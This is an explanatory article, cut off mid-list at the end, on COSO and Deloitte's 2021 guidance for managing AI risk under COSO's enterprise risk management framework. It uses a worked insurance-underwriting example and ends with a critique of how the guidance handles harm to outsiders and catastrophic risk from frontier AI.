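# COSO and Deloitte's 2021 guidance on managing AI risk with the COSO enterprise risk management framework

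## 1985 to 2021: COSO, enterprise risk management and Deloitte's part

*Realize the Full Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Keri Calagna, Brian Cassidy and Amy Park, is a guidance paper for companies adopting artificial intelligence (AI). All three authors worked at Deloitte & Touche LLP, Deloitte's US audit and risk advisory firm. The paper came out on 15 September 2021 under the name of COSO, a private US body that publishes frameworks on risk and control. It applies COSO's 2017 framework for enterprise risk management (ERM) to companies whose decisions or products depend on AI. ERM means managing all of an organisation's risks together, under the board, in relation to its strategy and objectives, instead of leaving each department to manage its own.

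### COSO and its two frameworks

COSO stands for the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission. In 1985, according to COSO, five US professional associations sponsored a private inquiry into why companies publish fraudulent accounts. They were the American Accounting Association, the American Institute of CPAs, Financial Executives International, the Institute of Internal Auditors and the body now called the Institute of Management Accountants. The inquiry took its name from its chairman, James C. Treadway, a former member of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The same five associations still sponsor COSO, and each has a seat on its board.

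The Treadway Commission's 1987 report included a recommendation on internal control, the checks and routines that keep a company's operations, reports and legal compliance in order. David Landsittel, a former COSO chairman, recalled in the SEC Historical Society's *COSO at 30 Years* (2015) that several professional bodies had their own pronouncements, but there was no single benchmark for effective internal control. COSO hired the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand to write one. The work took three years, and *Internal Control – Integrated Framework* was published in 1992.

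Larry Rittenberg, another former chairman, said at the same event that the framework had less effect in the 1990s than expected. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 required managers of public companies to report on their internal controls over financial reporting, and their auditors to attest to those reports. Companies needed a standard for assessing their controls, and COSO's was the most comprehensive. Much of COSO's authority with boards and auditors probably comes from this episode, which had nothing to do with AI or ERM. COSO revised the framework in 2013.

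The ERM framework is separate from COSO's internal control framework and has a wider scope. COSO defines internal control as a process that gives "reasonable assurance" that an organisation will meet its objectives in operations, reporting and compliance. It treats setting those objectives, and deciding how much risk to take in pursuing them, as preconditions for internal control but as part of ERM. At a bank that scores loan applicants with an AI model, for example, internal control covers matters such as whether the approved version of the model is the one in use and whether somebody reviews the cases in which staff overrule it. Under ERM, the directors also ask whether the bank should lend this way at all and how the new business affects the risks it already carries.

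ERM also covers opportunities, which COSO leaves out of internal control. Sarbanes-Oxley gives companies a reason to use the internal control framework, while adoption of the ERM framework is voluntary, as IAS Plus' *COSO's Updated ERM Framework* notes. Calagna and her co-authors based their 2021 guidance on the ERM framework, but COSO's February 2026 publication on generative AI uses the internal control framework.

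### The 2017 framework

COSO issued its first enterprise risk management (ERM) framework in 2004. The accounting firm PwC wrote the updated version, which COSO issued in 2017. *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017), the executive summary of that version, describes ERM as the culture, capabilities and practices that an organisation builds into the way it sets and carries out strategy. It also says that ERM is not a department or a checklist.

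The emphasis on strategy is the main change from 2004. Companies had mostly asked what might go wrong with a strategy they had already chosen. COSO wanted them to ask also whether the strategy fits the organisation's mission and values, and what risks come with choosing it. For example, a retailer that hands its customer service to chatbots may suffer if they break down. Even if they work perfectly, the retailer may lose the personal service it was known for or become dependent on a single supplier. COSO considers poor fit and unexamined implications the most significant causes of lost value.

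The framework has five components, with twenty principles distributed among them.

| Component | Principles |
|---|---|
| Governance and culture | 1. The board oversees risk. 2. The organisation sets up operating structures. 3. It defines the culture it wants. 4. It shows commitment to its core values. 5. It attracts, develops and keeps capable people. |
| Strategy and objective-setting | 6. It analyses its business context. 7. It defines its risk appetite. 8. It evaluates alternative strategies. 9. It formulates business objectives. |
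| Performance | 10. It identifies risks. 11. It assesses how severe they are. 12. It ranks them. 13. It chooses and carries out responses. 14. It develops a portfolio view. |
| Review and revision | 15. It assesses substantial changes. 16. It reviews risk and performance. 17. It improves its risk management. |
| Information, communication and reporting | 18. It makes use of information and technology. 19. It communicates information about risk. 20. It reports on risk, culture and performance. |

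COSO explains each principle in one sentence in the summary. Under the tenth, which matters most for what follows, an organisation identifies risk "that impacts the performance of strategy and business objectives". Risk here always means risk to the organisation's own objectives. Harm to people outside the organisation counts when it affects those objectives, for instance because the company has made customer safety one of them or expects a lawsuit.

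None of the twenty principles is specific to AI. COSO's 2017 summary lists AI as one of four trends that would affect ERM, and presents it mainly as a tool that could help risk managers find patterns they had missed. The 2021 paper addresses AI as a source of risk.

Risk appetite is the broadest of a handful of terms that recur throughout COSO's writing and the AI guidance. *Establishing Your Company's Risk Appetite*, an accounting firm's summary of COSO's 2020 guidance, defines it as the types and amount of risk, stated broadly, that an organisation will accept in pursuit of value. For example, a hospital group might decide to experiment freely with AI for scheduling staff but hardly at all with AI for diagnosis.

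Risk tolerance is narrower and is usually stated as a number. COSO defines it as the acceptable variation in performance relative to an objective. GARP, an association of risk professionals, gives the example of an invented company whose board wants staff turnover to stay between 2% and 5%. The range has a lower limit as well as an upper one because the term refers to variation, not damage. In writing on AI safety, the same term can mean a level of harm that must never be exceeded, so readers who move between the two fields can easily confuse the two meanings.

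Residual risk is the risk that remains after an organisation has responded to it. If an insurer has staff check every claim its model rejects, the residual risk is that the staff will miss some wrongful rejections. Under ERM, managers compare the residual risk with the level of risk the organisation has said it will accept.

A portfolio view is a combined picture of risk across the whole organisation. COSO requires one for ERM but not for internal control, which deals with objectives individually. A bank might find each of its twenty AI models acceptable on its own, then discover that all twenty draw on the same data supplier, so that one fault there would disable them all. Paul Sobel, COSO's chairman in 2021, raised this sort of problem when he told the Journal of Accountancy, for *How to use COSO to implement and scale AI projects* (2021), that some companies were implementing AI projects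 one at a time without considering how AI as a whole fitted their governance and strategy.

The three lines model comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors, one of COSO's sponsors, and divides the work of managing risk. Operating managers form the first line and own the risks they create. Risk and compliance staff form the second line, which supports and challenges those managers. Internal audit is the third line and gives independent assurance, as Accounting Today's *IIA updates Three Lines Model to stress risk management and governance* describes. At a lender, the credit department runs the scoring model, the risk office questions its assumptions, and internal auditors check whether both have done their jobs. The model used to be called the "Three Lines of Defense". The IIA (2020) dropped the last two words because decisions about risk also involve seizing opportunities, but Calagna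 and colleagues still used the old name a year later.

### The standing of the 2021 paper

COSO commissioned the paper and Deloitte wrote it. COSO (2021) used the word "co-authored" in its press release, though the title page names only three people, all from Deloitte. This arrangement was normal for COSO, which had relied on Coopers & Lybrand in 1992 and on PwC in 2017. In July 2021, seven weeks before the AI paper, COSO released a similar paper on cloud computing by two authors from Crowe, another accounting firm.

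The 2021 paper gives advice on applying a framework and is neither a framework nor a rule. COSO's web page for its *Enterprise Risk Management* publications lists it under "ERM Guidance Documents", apart from the 2017 framework and next to papers on cyber risk, compliance, and environmental and social risk. Companies adopt the framework voluntarily, so they are also free to ignore the paper. In disclaimers on the closing pages, COSO and Deloitte tell readers not to base any business decision on the paper without professional advice. Accounting firms attach such wording to much of what they publish, so it is weak evidence of how seriously the recommendations were meant, but it leaves all the responsibility with the company.

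One phrase in the paper needs some explanation. Calagna and colleagues draw on a second scheme, Deloitte's Trustworthy AI framework, and describe it as "not authoritative". Accountants use that word for standards against which they can hold somebody's work, and COSO applies it to its own internal control framework of 2013. Deloitte's scheme has no such status. The authors add that no authoritative framework for AI ethics existed at the time. Theirs consists of six qualities that an AI system should have:

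- Fair and impartial: internal and external checks help the system treat everyone it affects equitably.
- Transparent and explainable: people can find out how the system uses their data and reaches its decisions, and the algorithm is open to inspection.
- Responsible and accountable: the company has settled who answers for the system's output.
- Robust and reliable: the system produces consistent results.
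- Privacy: the company uses customers' data only for the purpose it stated, and customers can opt in or out of sharing it.
- Safe and secure: the company protects the system from risks, including cyberattack, that could cause physical or digital harm.

COSO's principles deal with who oversees, who decides and who reports to whom in an organisation, and they would apply equally to cloud computing. Deloitte's six qualities tell people in that organisation what to look for when they examine an AI system, and much of the paper's AI-specific content depends on them. The paper sets no measure or threshold for any of the six, so each company must decide for itself how fair or reliable a system needs to be.

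### The survey behind the guidance

To show that companies needed the advice, Calagna and colleagues relied mainly on their own firm's research. Deloitte's *Thriving in the era of pervasive AI*, published in 2020, is the third edition of its "State of AI in the Enterprise" survey. Between October and December 2019, Deloitte surveyed 2,737 executives in nine countries, including 1,104 in the United States. Just under half ran IT functions and the rest worked elsewhere in the business; 70% were chief executives, chief information officers or others of that rank. Every company had already adopted AI, and every respondent had some say or expertise in how it did so. The results therefore show how people in charge of AI rated their own companies before the pandemic and well before general-purpose chatbots.

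More than half of the respondents reported "major" or "extreme" concern about each of the eleven risks on Deloitte's list. Cybersecurity ranked highest, at 62%, while 39% considered their organisation "fully prepared" for it. About 56% agreed that their organisation was slowing its adoption of AI because of emerging risks. Calagna and colleagues argue that companies that want to stay competitive may not be able to go slow for long, and would do better to manage the risks than to keep "tapping the brakes".

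The survey also covered companies' practices. Deloitte sorted the companies into "Starters", "Skilled" and "Seasoned" by how many AI systems they had put into use and how much expertise they claimed. For the three practices in the table below, the guidance gives only averages across the groups.

| Practice | Starters | Skilled | Seasoned | Average in the 2021 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One executive in charge of AI-related risks | 22% | 27% | 28% | about 26% |
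| Formal inventory of all AI in use | 32% | 35% | 35% | about 34% |
| Internal audit and testing of AI | 39% | 38% | 43% | about 40% |

The averages are sound, but the separate columns support the guidance better. Companies with long experience of AI were barely more likely than beginners to keep a list of the systems they ran. If experience alone does not lead companies to keep even a list, they may need a deliberate programme.

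COSO and Deloitte handle the cybersecurity figures less carefully. Their chart correctly labels the 39% figure "fully prepared", but in the text they write that 62% have significant concerns and "only 39% are addressing these risks". A company can be working hard on a risk without considering itself fully prepared for it. In an endnote to the survey, Deloitte reports that roughly another four in ten called themselves "somewhat prepared" for each risk. If those respondents are counted, nearly eight in ten had done something about cybersecurity, about twice the share the text implies. COSO and Deloitte make the same substitution for the use of personal data without consent, where 57% were concerned and 37% fully prepared.

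The error makes the need look greater than it was, and Deloitte sells services to meet that need. According to the biographies at the end of the paper, Cassidy leads the firm's work on assurance for algorithms and AI, Park develops ideas for new services in areas that include AI, and Calagna advises boards on risk governance. The paper suggests that companies without the right skills bring in external advisers. Nothing indicates that the error was deliberate, and Deloitte's own report on the survey gives the correct figures. But Deloitte ran the survey, devised the six qualities, wrote the guidance and stood to gain from companies that followed it. The survey supports the modest claim that in 2019 most companies using AI lacked basic routines for overseeing it. It contains no evidence that adopting COSO's framework would have supplied those routines, because Deloitte did not ask respondents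 whether they used the framework.

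## September 2021: what the guidance tells a company to do

Most of the 2021 paper describes the kinds of routines that companies in the survey lacked. Calagna and colleagues first explain how a company builds a machine learning model, a program that derives its rules from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. They argue that to help monitor controls over AI, directors need a basic understanding of what it does and how people build it. They then apply each of COSO's five components to AI.

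COSO and Deloitte think some models need more attention than others. A model that suggests which song to play next carries little risk, while one that decides the terms of an insurance policy carries more because it automates decisions that people used to make. The example below uses invented figures for a fictitious life insurer, whose underwriting model approves or declines applications for cover.

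### Building a model in six steps

Calagna and colleagues divide the work as follows:

1. Problem definition: the company decides what business problem it wants to solve and how machine learning could help. The insurer wants to answer routine applications in minutes instead of weeks.
2. Data profiling: it identifies the data it has and the data it still needs, and makes sure they are fair and balanced. The insurer has ten years of applications, medical histories and claims.
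3. Data preparation: it cleans the data, puts them into a consistent form and plans its tests. The insurer sets aside a fifth of the old applications so that it can try the model on cases the model has not met.
4. Algorithm evaluation: data scientists select suitable methods, often developing several in parallel, and settle the criteria for comparing them. The insurer's team finds that a neural network is slightly more accurate than a decision tree but harder to explain to an applicant it turns down.
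5. Model development: the team trains, tests and validates the candidates. It also uses techniques such as regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting the quirks of its training data.
6. Deployment, monitoring and maintenance: the company puts the model to work, watches its performance and corrects for model drift, the decline in accuracy as conditions move away from those in the training data. A model that predicts electricity consumption, for instance, needs updating as more households install solar panels.

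The paper has no table that matches these steps to COSO's components. The one below is a reconstruction from its text.

| Step | COSO components | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | Governance and culture; strategy and objective-setting | Names a responsible executive, records the model's purpose, checks it against risk appetite and adds it to an inventory |
| Data profiling | Governance and culture; performance | Sets rules for collecting and using data, and checks whether the data represent the right people |
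| Data preparation | Performance | Looks for errors and historical bias, and keeps track of each version of the data |
| Algorithm evaluation | Strategy and objective-setting; performance | Chooses indicators and tolerances, and decides how accurate and explainable the model must be |
| Model development | Performance | Tests for hidden bias, chooses a response to each risk and keeps track of each version of the model |
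| Deployment, monitoring and maintenance | Performance; review and revision; information, communication and reporting | Tests the live model repeatedly, reassesses it after changes, reports to the board and keeps a crisis plan |

### The board, the executive and the limits

Boards are often not involved in AI projects, or know too little to ask managers the right questions. Calagna and colleagues want directors to understand how the company judges AI risk and to decide how risky a project must be before senior leaders oversee it. A few simple models may need little attention from senior leaders, but models that affect patient care or customer safety need close oversight by a senior executive working with the chief risk officer.

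The paper also lists underwriting among the judgements that can raise ethical concerns because they affect people so heavily. The insurer's board therefore classes the model as high-risk and makes the chief operating officer responsible for it. The paper recommends a written statement of each algorithm's purpose, so the chief operating officer's team writes that the model should decide routine applications quickly and treat groups of applicants fairly. Including fairness in the statement gives the company a basis for judging a fast but unfair model a failure.

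Under strategy and objective-setting, the company decides what it wants from AI and how much risk it will take to get it. Sobel, COSO's chairman, told the Journal of Accountancy that an AI project should serve a strategy: "You're not doing it just because you can." The AI paper refers readers to COSO's 2020 guidance for how to define risk appetite. Radical Compliance's *New COSO Risk Appetite Guidance* (2020) says some of that guidance reads like a bad PowerPoint presentation, but finds plenty of specific examples in it. The AI paper also suggests that companies compare themselves with their peers, which is a weak safeguard because a company whose whole industry tolerates unfair models could conclude that its own are acceptable.

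The insurer's directors declare that they will take moderate risks to speed up decisions but very little risk of treating groups unfairly. Managers then turn this into two numbers:

- Error rate: they aim for 4% and tolerate up to 5%. An error is any decision that an experienced underwriter, on rereading the file, would reverse.
- Ratio of approval rates: they divide the approval rate of the less successful group by that of the more successful one, and investigate if the result falls below 0.80.

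The 0.80 comes from the "four-fifths rule" in US employment practice, which treats a lower ratio as a warning sign of discrimination. The rule developed around employers' selection procedures, as the National Law Review notes, so an insurer has to decide whether it suits underwriting. Its place in employment is also uncertain, because by October 2026 the US employment regulator had sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old guidelines on inadvertent discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

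Calagna and colleagues advise companies to set indicators and tolerances while developing the algorithm, so that the early results provide a baseline. At launch, the insurer's model has an error rate of 4.1%. It approves 62% of applicants in one group and 54% in the other, a ratio of 0.87.

The insurer also enters the model in an inventory of all the AI it uses. Only about a third of the companies in Deloitte's survey kept such an inventory. The paper does not specify what an entry should contain. A useful entry would probably give the model's purpose, owner, data sources and current version.

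### Five responses and five reviews

The performance component covers finding, ranking and responding to risks. Calagna and colleagues suggest ranking models by how much accuracy, reliability and transparency their use requires. They list five possible responses to a risk.

| Response | Meaning for an AI model | What the insurer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Leave the risk as it is. If it lies outside the company's appetite, the board or a similar body generally has to approve. | Keep the model running unchanged |
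| Avoid | Stop using the model, narrow its use or make it simpler. | Send some kinds of application to human underwriters |
| Pursue | Take on more risk for better performance, within tolerance. | Let the model decide on larger policies |
| Reduce | Add processes and controls until the residual risk is acceptable. | Have staff check a share of the refusals |
| Share | Transfer part of the risk to somebody else. | Pay a specialist firm to monitor the model |

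The five categories come from COSO's 2017 framework and are not specific to AI. *Applying enterprise risk management to environmental, social and governance-related risks* (2018), by COSO and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, had already applied them to risks such as climate and human rights. It includes two useful points missing from the AI paper. A company that accepts a risk often needs to closely watch the assumptions that made the risk acceptable. A company may also combine responses, for example by reinforcing a building against hurricanes and insuring it.

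The "share" response fits AI least well. The AI paper's example is outsourcing the development, implementation or monitoring of a model, but outsourcing the work may not transfer the risk. If a supplier's model wrongly declines applicants, they will still complain to the insurer. A contract that makes the supplier pay for such failures would come closer to sharing the risk, but the paper does not mention one.

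To reduce risk, a company needs to know how its models behave. Calagna and colleagues recommend testing throughout a system's life and describe five reviews:

- Risk review: the company looks for anything that could stop the project from meeting its goals, including cyberattack, poor data, bias and ethical problems. It compares the residual risk with its appetite and shows senior managers and the board a portfolio view of all its AI projects.
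- Data review: analysts check the quality of the data and look for correlations and traces of past bias. If the insurer's underwriters treated one group harshly ten years ago, their decisions are in the training data.
- Model review: analysts examine the algorithm's form and parameters for flaws in how it reaches decisions, then run it on real data to find hidden biases.
- Implementation review: the company checks that the algorithm works correctly and is likely to remain robust, effective and fair.
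- Post-deployment review: it tests the live model again and again, probably with software that monitors the data and the model continuously.

A company may delete race and gender from its data and still have a biased model, because other variables can act as proxies for them. A postcode, for example, may reveal a good deal about an applicant's ethnicity. For the model review, the paper tells reviewers to look for correlations between such variables and the protected characteristic, and to test them for statistical significance. It slightly overstates what the test shows when it says a significant result means the relationship is not due to chance. Such a result means only that chance alone would rarely produce so strong a relationship.

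To carry out this test, the insurer has to know or estimate each applicant's group. In 2023 Colorado's insurance regulator drafted a testing rule for life insurers. Under the draft, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2023), insurers would have used estimates of customers' race and ethnicity based on their names and addresses. Such estimates may conflict with the privacy rule among Deloitte's six qualities. Calagna and colleagues recommend both the privacy rule and the fairness test but don't discuss how a company should reconcile them.

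### When the model drifts

Review and revision, the fourth component, covers what happens after launch. Calagna and colleagues ask companies to keep testing their models and to reassess risks when the technology, its uses or the law changes. They also want each company to define which results call for further investigation and to make particular people responsible for acting on them, though software can send the alerts.

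Six months after launch, the insurer's error rate has risen to 5.6%, above its tolerance of 5%. The model now approves 62% of applicants in one group and 49% in the other. The ratio is 49 ÷ 62, or 0.79, just below the trigger of 0.80.

The monitoring software alerts the head of underwriting, who runs the model day to day and belongs to the first of the three lines. It also alerts the risk office, the second line, so that reporting the problem does not depend on the person with the most reason to play it down. The chief risk officer informs the chief operating officer the same day and the chair of the board's risk committee that week, because the directors had said they would accept very little risk of unfairness.

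The company should check how reliable the figures are before acting on them. Suppose the error rate comes from a check of 500 files, in which underwriters would have reversed 28 decisions. If the true rate were exactly 5%, a sample of that size would contain 28 or more errors about three times in ten, so the check cannot establish whether the model has passed the limit. The gap in approvals is more reliable, because with 1,000 applicants in each group, chance would almost never produce a difference of 13 percentage points. Yet six more approvals in the second group would have raised the ratio to 0.80 and prevented the alert. The paper recommends thresholds but gives no advice on sample sizes or on how long a breach should last before it counts.

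The underwriting team traces the change to a new online broker, whose customers have shorter medical records than the people in the training data. The model treats a short record as a warning sign, and applicants in the second group are more likely to have one. The insurer avoids part of the risk by sending the broker's customers to human underwriters, and reduces the rest by retraining the model and rechecking recent refusals. This leaves some residual risk, because the human underwriters may also be biased against short records.

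Retraining may also improve one figure while worsening the other. If people with short records do make more claims, approving more of them could raise both the ratio and the error rate. Calagna and colleagues want models to be fair and reliable but do not say which should take priority when the two conflict. The directors' statement of appetite helps because it puts fairness ahead of speed, but it sets no limit on the extra errors they would accept to achieve it.

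Retraining the model is a substantial change, so the insurer repeats the data and model reviews and sets a new baseline. Because the insurer has kept a record of every version, its internal auditors (the third line) can check what the team changed and whether the alert reached the right people.

### What the board sees

The last component is information, communication and reporting. Calagna and colleagues propose a single AI risk report for executives and directors, with performance measures, risk indicators and the results of monitoring. They do not include a sample. GARP illustrates its staff turnover example with a dashboard that shows past and current levels, the limits, the trend and a comment from the risk manager responsible for independent reporting. An equivalent for the insurer's model might look like this:

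| Indicator | At launch | Now | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 4.1% | 5.6% | No more than 5% | Human underwriters take the new broker's customers; team retrains the model |
| Ratio of approval rates | 0.87 | 0.79 | No less than 0.80 | As above, and staff recheck recent refusals |

The chief risk officer adds that both indicators are worsening, that the new version will take eight weeks, and that the insurer's fraud model uses data from the same broker. The last point comes from the portfolio view. To keep running the model unchanged for those eight weeks, the executives would have to ask the board to accept a risk outside its stated appetite.

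The company also needs a crisis plan, which Calagna and colleagues call a "crisis communications playbook". The plan sets out how the company will limit the damage from an incident, keep the business running and recover. If a newspaper published the two approval rates, the insurer would need to know who would speak to customers and regulators, and whether it still had enough underwriters to work without the model.

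### Five next steps, and how specific they are

Calagna and colleagues end with a "call to action" in five steps:

1. Bring all AI projects into one programme, with a governance structure and a senior executive in charge.
2. Write an AI risk strategy for the whole organisation that assigns roles, responsibilities and controls.
3. Assess every model for poor results, operational failures and bias, and record the known risks with the controls that address them.
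4. Develop a portfolio view of AI risks and report it to senior executives and the board.
5. Decide how to manage and report the risks. This includes setting metrics for each model's efficacy, fairness and transparency, with thresholds that trigger extra reviews and corrective action.

The first step has the same executive lead the AI programme and oversee its risks. This is hard to reconcile with the three lines model, which the paper recommends elsewhere and which separates those two jobs. The fourth step partly addresses the problem by involving the chief risk officer.

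The guidance is fairly specific about organisation. A company that followed it would have a named executive, a list of its models, a schedule of reviews and a way for bad news to reach the board. The guidance is much less specific about what counts as bad news. The fifth step calls for thresholds, but the paper gives neither values nor a method for choosing them. A second insurer with the same approval rates of 62% and 49% could set its trigger at 0.60 and follow the paper just as faithfully, but its board would receive no warning.

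The guidance understandably gives no numerical limit, since it covers every industry and insurance regulators have found it hard to set one for insurance alone. Troutman Pepper reports that Colorado's 2023 draft required further testing where approval rates differed by five percentage points or more, a threshold well below the example's 13-point gap. But the state had still not adopted testing rules when the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* advised life insurers on the reports due in December 2024. An undated vendor notice, ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, describes the same position for car and health insurers.

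Other states have concentrated on when and how to test. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2024), New York's 2024 circular to insurers lists the ratio of approval rates as one of several acceptable measures and requires tests before launch, at regular intervals and after material changes. According to Rodriguez (2026), in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, Connecticut proposed in December 2026 that insurers continuously test AI used in underwriting and claims and keep a means of halting unauthorised AI actions. The COSO paper's testing schedule is close to New York's. The paper lists withdrawing a model as a possible response, but does not recommend that companies have a mechanism ready for stopping one.

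The AI paper could have included a worked example, as COSO and WBCSD did in 2018 for a technology company worried about a product recall. The company looked at a comparable case, in which the manufacturer had paid $400 million to recall 4.1 million laptop batteries, or about $98 each. It had sold 5 million batteries itself, so a full recall at that price would cost roughly $490 million. The estimate is crude, but a manager can see how to make one. The AI paper has no such calculation, and its short cases, such as a factory that predicts when conveyor belts will fail, end before anyone has to choose a limit.

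Much of the remaining advice takes the form of questions. Each of the five component chapters ends with a box called "Points to Ponder", with twenty items in all. Sixteen can be answered yes or no, such as "Is there a crisis response plan in place?" These questions suit directors, whose job is largely to question managers, and even a director who knew nothing about AI could ask them at the next meeting. They are less useful to the managers who have to answer, because a manager can say yes on the strength of a one-page plan that nobody has rehearsed. COSO's later *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) goes into more detail and presents its contents as a translation of the 2021 principles into "concrete internal control practices".

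## Whose risks the guidance counts, and how far it reaches catastrophic risk

Calagna and colleagues wrote for directors, executives, chief risk officers and internal auditors at companies that adopt AI. Their examples come from ordinary business, such as a lender that scores applicants or a drug company that compares images of cells. These companies may build their own models, but each model does one job. They give no advice to developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, whose customers may use a model in ways the developer never planned.

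That was a reasonable choice of audience in 2021. But COSO and Deloitte also claim more broadly that AI "is like other technological components of an organization" and that effective ERM can therefore govern it. Directors of a frontier developer could use the same guidance, and how well it would serve them depends largely on which harms a company following it would count.

### Five risks and four consequences

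The paper names five kinds of AI risk and adds that there are others:

- bias and unreliable results, which come from unsuitable or unrepresentative data
- outputs that nobody can understand or explain
- inappropriate use of data
- attacks that extract data from a model or manipulate it
- "societal stresses" from the rapid spread of AI

It then lists four possible consequences: damage to reputation, loss of shareholder value, regulatory fines and lawsuits. All four fall on the company, consistent with the 2017 framework's view of risk. The list still covers a good deal of harm to outsiders, because courts and regulators often make companies pay for it. It covers harm less well when the harm is hard to trace or exceeds what the company could pay.

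The advice to manage risks "rather than tapping the brakes" is just as inward-looking. The guidance discusses the risk of losing ground to competitors, but not whether anybody outside the company would gain from the delay. Probably nobody would gain if a retailer delayed a recommendation system. But if a model might help somebody make a biological weapon, a few more months of testing could greatly benefit people who will never be its customers. Each developer that refuses to slow down because of competition also gives its rivals the same reason to refuse.

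### Harm to outsiders in the text

The guidance does mention harm to people outside the company. Calagna and colleagues write that mishandling data "can harm people", though the same sentence also mentions corporate reputation and shareholder value. They warn that hospitals that fail to monitor a diagnostic model may cause "medical harm". Deloitte's "safe and secure" quality covers physical harm, and a table of laws mentions people injured while using AI-driven products.

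Two phrases in the guidance refer to society more broadly. "Societal stresses" appears once, in the list of risks, with no explanation. It may refer to unemployment, since Deloitte's survey asked about jobs lost to automation, but none of the five reviews the guidance recommends checks for such stresses. The second phrase concerns models that make weighty judgements about people, such as who is eligible for a benefit. For these, the guidance recommends that companies assess how their oversight structures "engage with larger societal concerns, if applicable". It doesn't explain when such concerns are applicable, so each company can decide for itself.

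The word "existential" appears once in the guidance, in the name of a Cambridge research centre that studies threats to humanity's survival. The centre is one of eight "example players" in a table on regulation, alongside bodies such as the Partnership on AI, and its work is not discussed. The guidance never mentions weapons, mass casualties or a model that escapes its operators' control. It gives "cyber vulnerability testing" as a practical use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to make a sequence of decisions, but doesn't add that an attacker could use the same skill.

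Most of the harms in the paper therefore happen to one patient or one customer at a time. The largest accident the paper covers is probably one at a factory, since it classes models that control manufacturing as high-risk.

### Catastrophes in the closing diagram

The paper does use the word "catastrophes" once, in a diagram near the end that divides a company's risks into three kinds.

| Kind of risk | Where it comes from | Examples in the paper |
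|---|---|---|
| Imposed | External factors that the company can neither control nor avoid | Catastrophes, regulatory changes |
| Calculated | Strategic and operational choices that the company makes to create value | New markets and products, adoption of new technology |
| Self-inflicted | Day-to-day operations, decisions and behaviour | Poor judgement, gaps in compliance |

The guidance treats a catastrophe as something like an earthquake, which strikes the company from outside. But suppose a developer releases a model and a terrorist group uses it to make a pathogen that kills thousands of people. That risk is imposed on everyone except the developer, which could have withheld the model.

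Calculated risk is the closest fit, since releasing a model is a strategic choice and the model is a new product. But a company that enters a new market mainly risks its own money, and its owners and creditors bear most of the loss if the venture fails. The people who die in the example had no part in the decision. Self-inflicted risk does not fit well either, because a developer could comply with every rule, exercise ordinary care and still cause the disaster.

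The gap comes from the diagram's two axes, which measure how far the company can control a risk and the expected reward, defined as value to the organisation. Neither measures who bears the loss. The classification matters because Calagna and colleagues advise companies to take advantage of calculated risks with high rewards. A board that classed the pathogen case as a calculated risk would be reading advice about business ventures.

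### A release that pays the company and costs society

An invented example shows how much can depend on whose losses a board counts. A developer expects to earn $0.2 billion from releasing a model, but the release has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $500 billion of harm. The company is worth $50 billion, so it can lose no more than that, whatever a court orders it to pay.

The expected loss is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. For the company, that is $50 billion ÷ 1,000, or $50 million. For society, including the company, it is $500 billion ÷ 1,000, or $500 million.

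| | Company | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings from the release | $0.2bn | $0.2bn |
| Loss if the disaster happens | $50bn | $500bn |
| Expected loss | $0.05bn | $0.5bn |
| Expected result | Gain of $0.15bn | Loss of $0.3bn |
| Chance of disaster at which the release breaks even | 1 in 250 | 1 in 2,500 |

A board that looks only at the company accepts the release, although it costs society more than it earns. The last row shows that such a board would tolerate ten times as high a chance of disaster as society should. (The table leaves out whatever customers gain beyond the price they pay. If that came to more than $0.3 billion, the release would be worthwhile after all.)

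Many boards would refuse a 1-in-1,000 chance of ruin for the sake of $0.2 billion, even if the average outcome favored taking it, and a statement of risk appetite is a good place to say so. But fear of ruin only partly substitutes for concern about outsiders, because once the harm is large enough to bankrupt the company, any further harm adds nothing to the company's own loss. Suppose a safeguard costing $10 million would reduce the harm from $500 billion to $60 billion. It would lower society's expected loss by $440 billion ÷ 1,000, or $0.44 billion, which is 44 times its cost. The company would gain nothing from it, since $60 billion of liability would still bankrupt it.

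A defender of COSO's approach can reply that a board may include harm to outsiders in the company's values and risk appetite. The guidance supports this, since Calagna and colleagues want companies to check that each use of AI is consistent with their values, and say that a company's definition of success should be "not just financial or operational". If the directors in the example counted every dollar of harm to outsiders as a dollar of their own, they would compare $0.2 billion with $0.5 billion and cancel the release. The rest of the ERM process, including reviews, thresholds and reports, would then use the larger figure, which would benefit the public.

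But the guidance does not require directors to make that declaration. A rival that omitted outsiders from its statement of risk appetite might also do better commercially, which would put pressure on the first developer's directors to omit them too. Comparing themselves with their peers, as the paper suggests, could add to that pressure.

### A limit from outside the company

Unlike COSO, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk tolerance as the total risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. Campos and colleagues argue that regulators would ideally set this tolerance through a democratic process. Most of them worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk.

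Their model is aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration wants catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. A manufacturer cannot relax that limit for a new aircraft, even if it would sell well. If a regulator had set a limit of 1 in 10,000 for disasters on the scale of the invented example, the release would exceed it however much it earned.

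AI had no such regulator when they wrote, so Campos and colleagues ask developers to set and document a tolerance themselves in the meantime, after consulting the public, and to justify any large departure from the norms of other dangerous industries. This brings the proposal closer to COSO's, since the company still chooses the number, but the number must be explicit and describe harm to society. Their example is a limit of a 10% chance per year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. Ten per cent is high for that kind of event, but readers can object to it because it is explicit.

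The next step is risk modelling, in which the developer writes out, event by event, how a model's abilities could lead to real harm and estimates the probability of each event. Nuclear engineers do this both by following an initial fault forward to its possible consequences and by working backward from an accident to everything that could have caused it. For AI, a developer might ask a panel of experts which hacking tasks a model would have to master before it raised a criminal gang's chance of getting malware into a large US company by 10 percentage points. The developer can then test models on those tasks to judge whether they have reached that level of risk.

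From the risk model the developer derives indicators in pairs:

- A key risk indicator measures how dangerous the model has become, usually by its score on a test of some ability.
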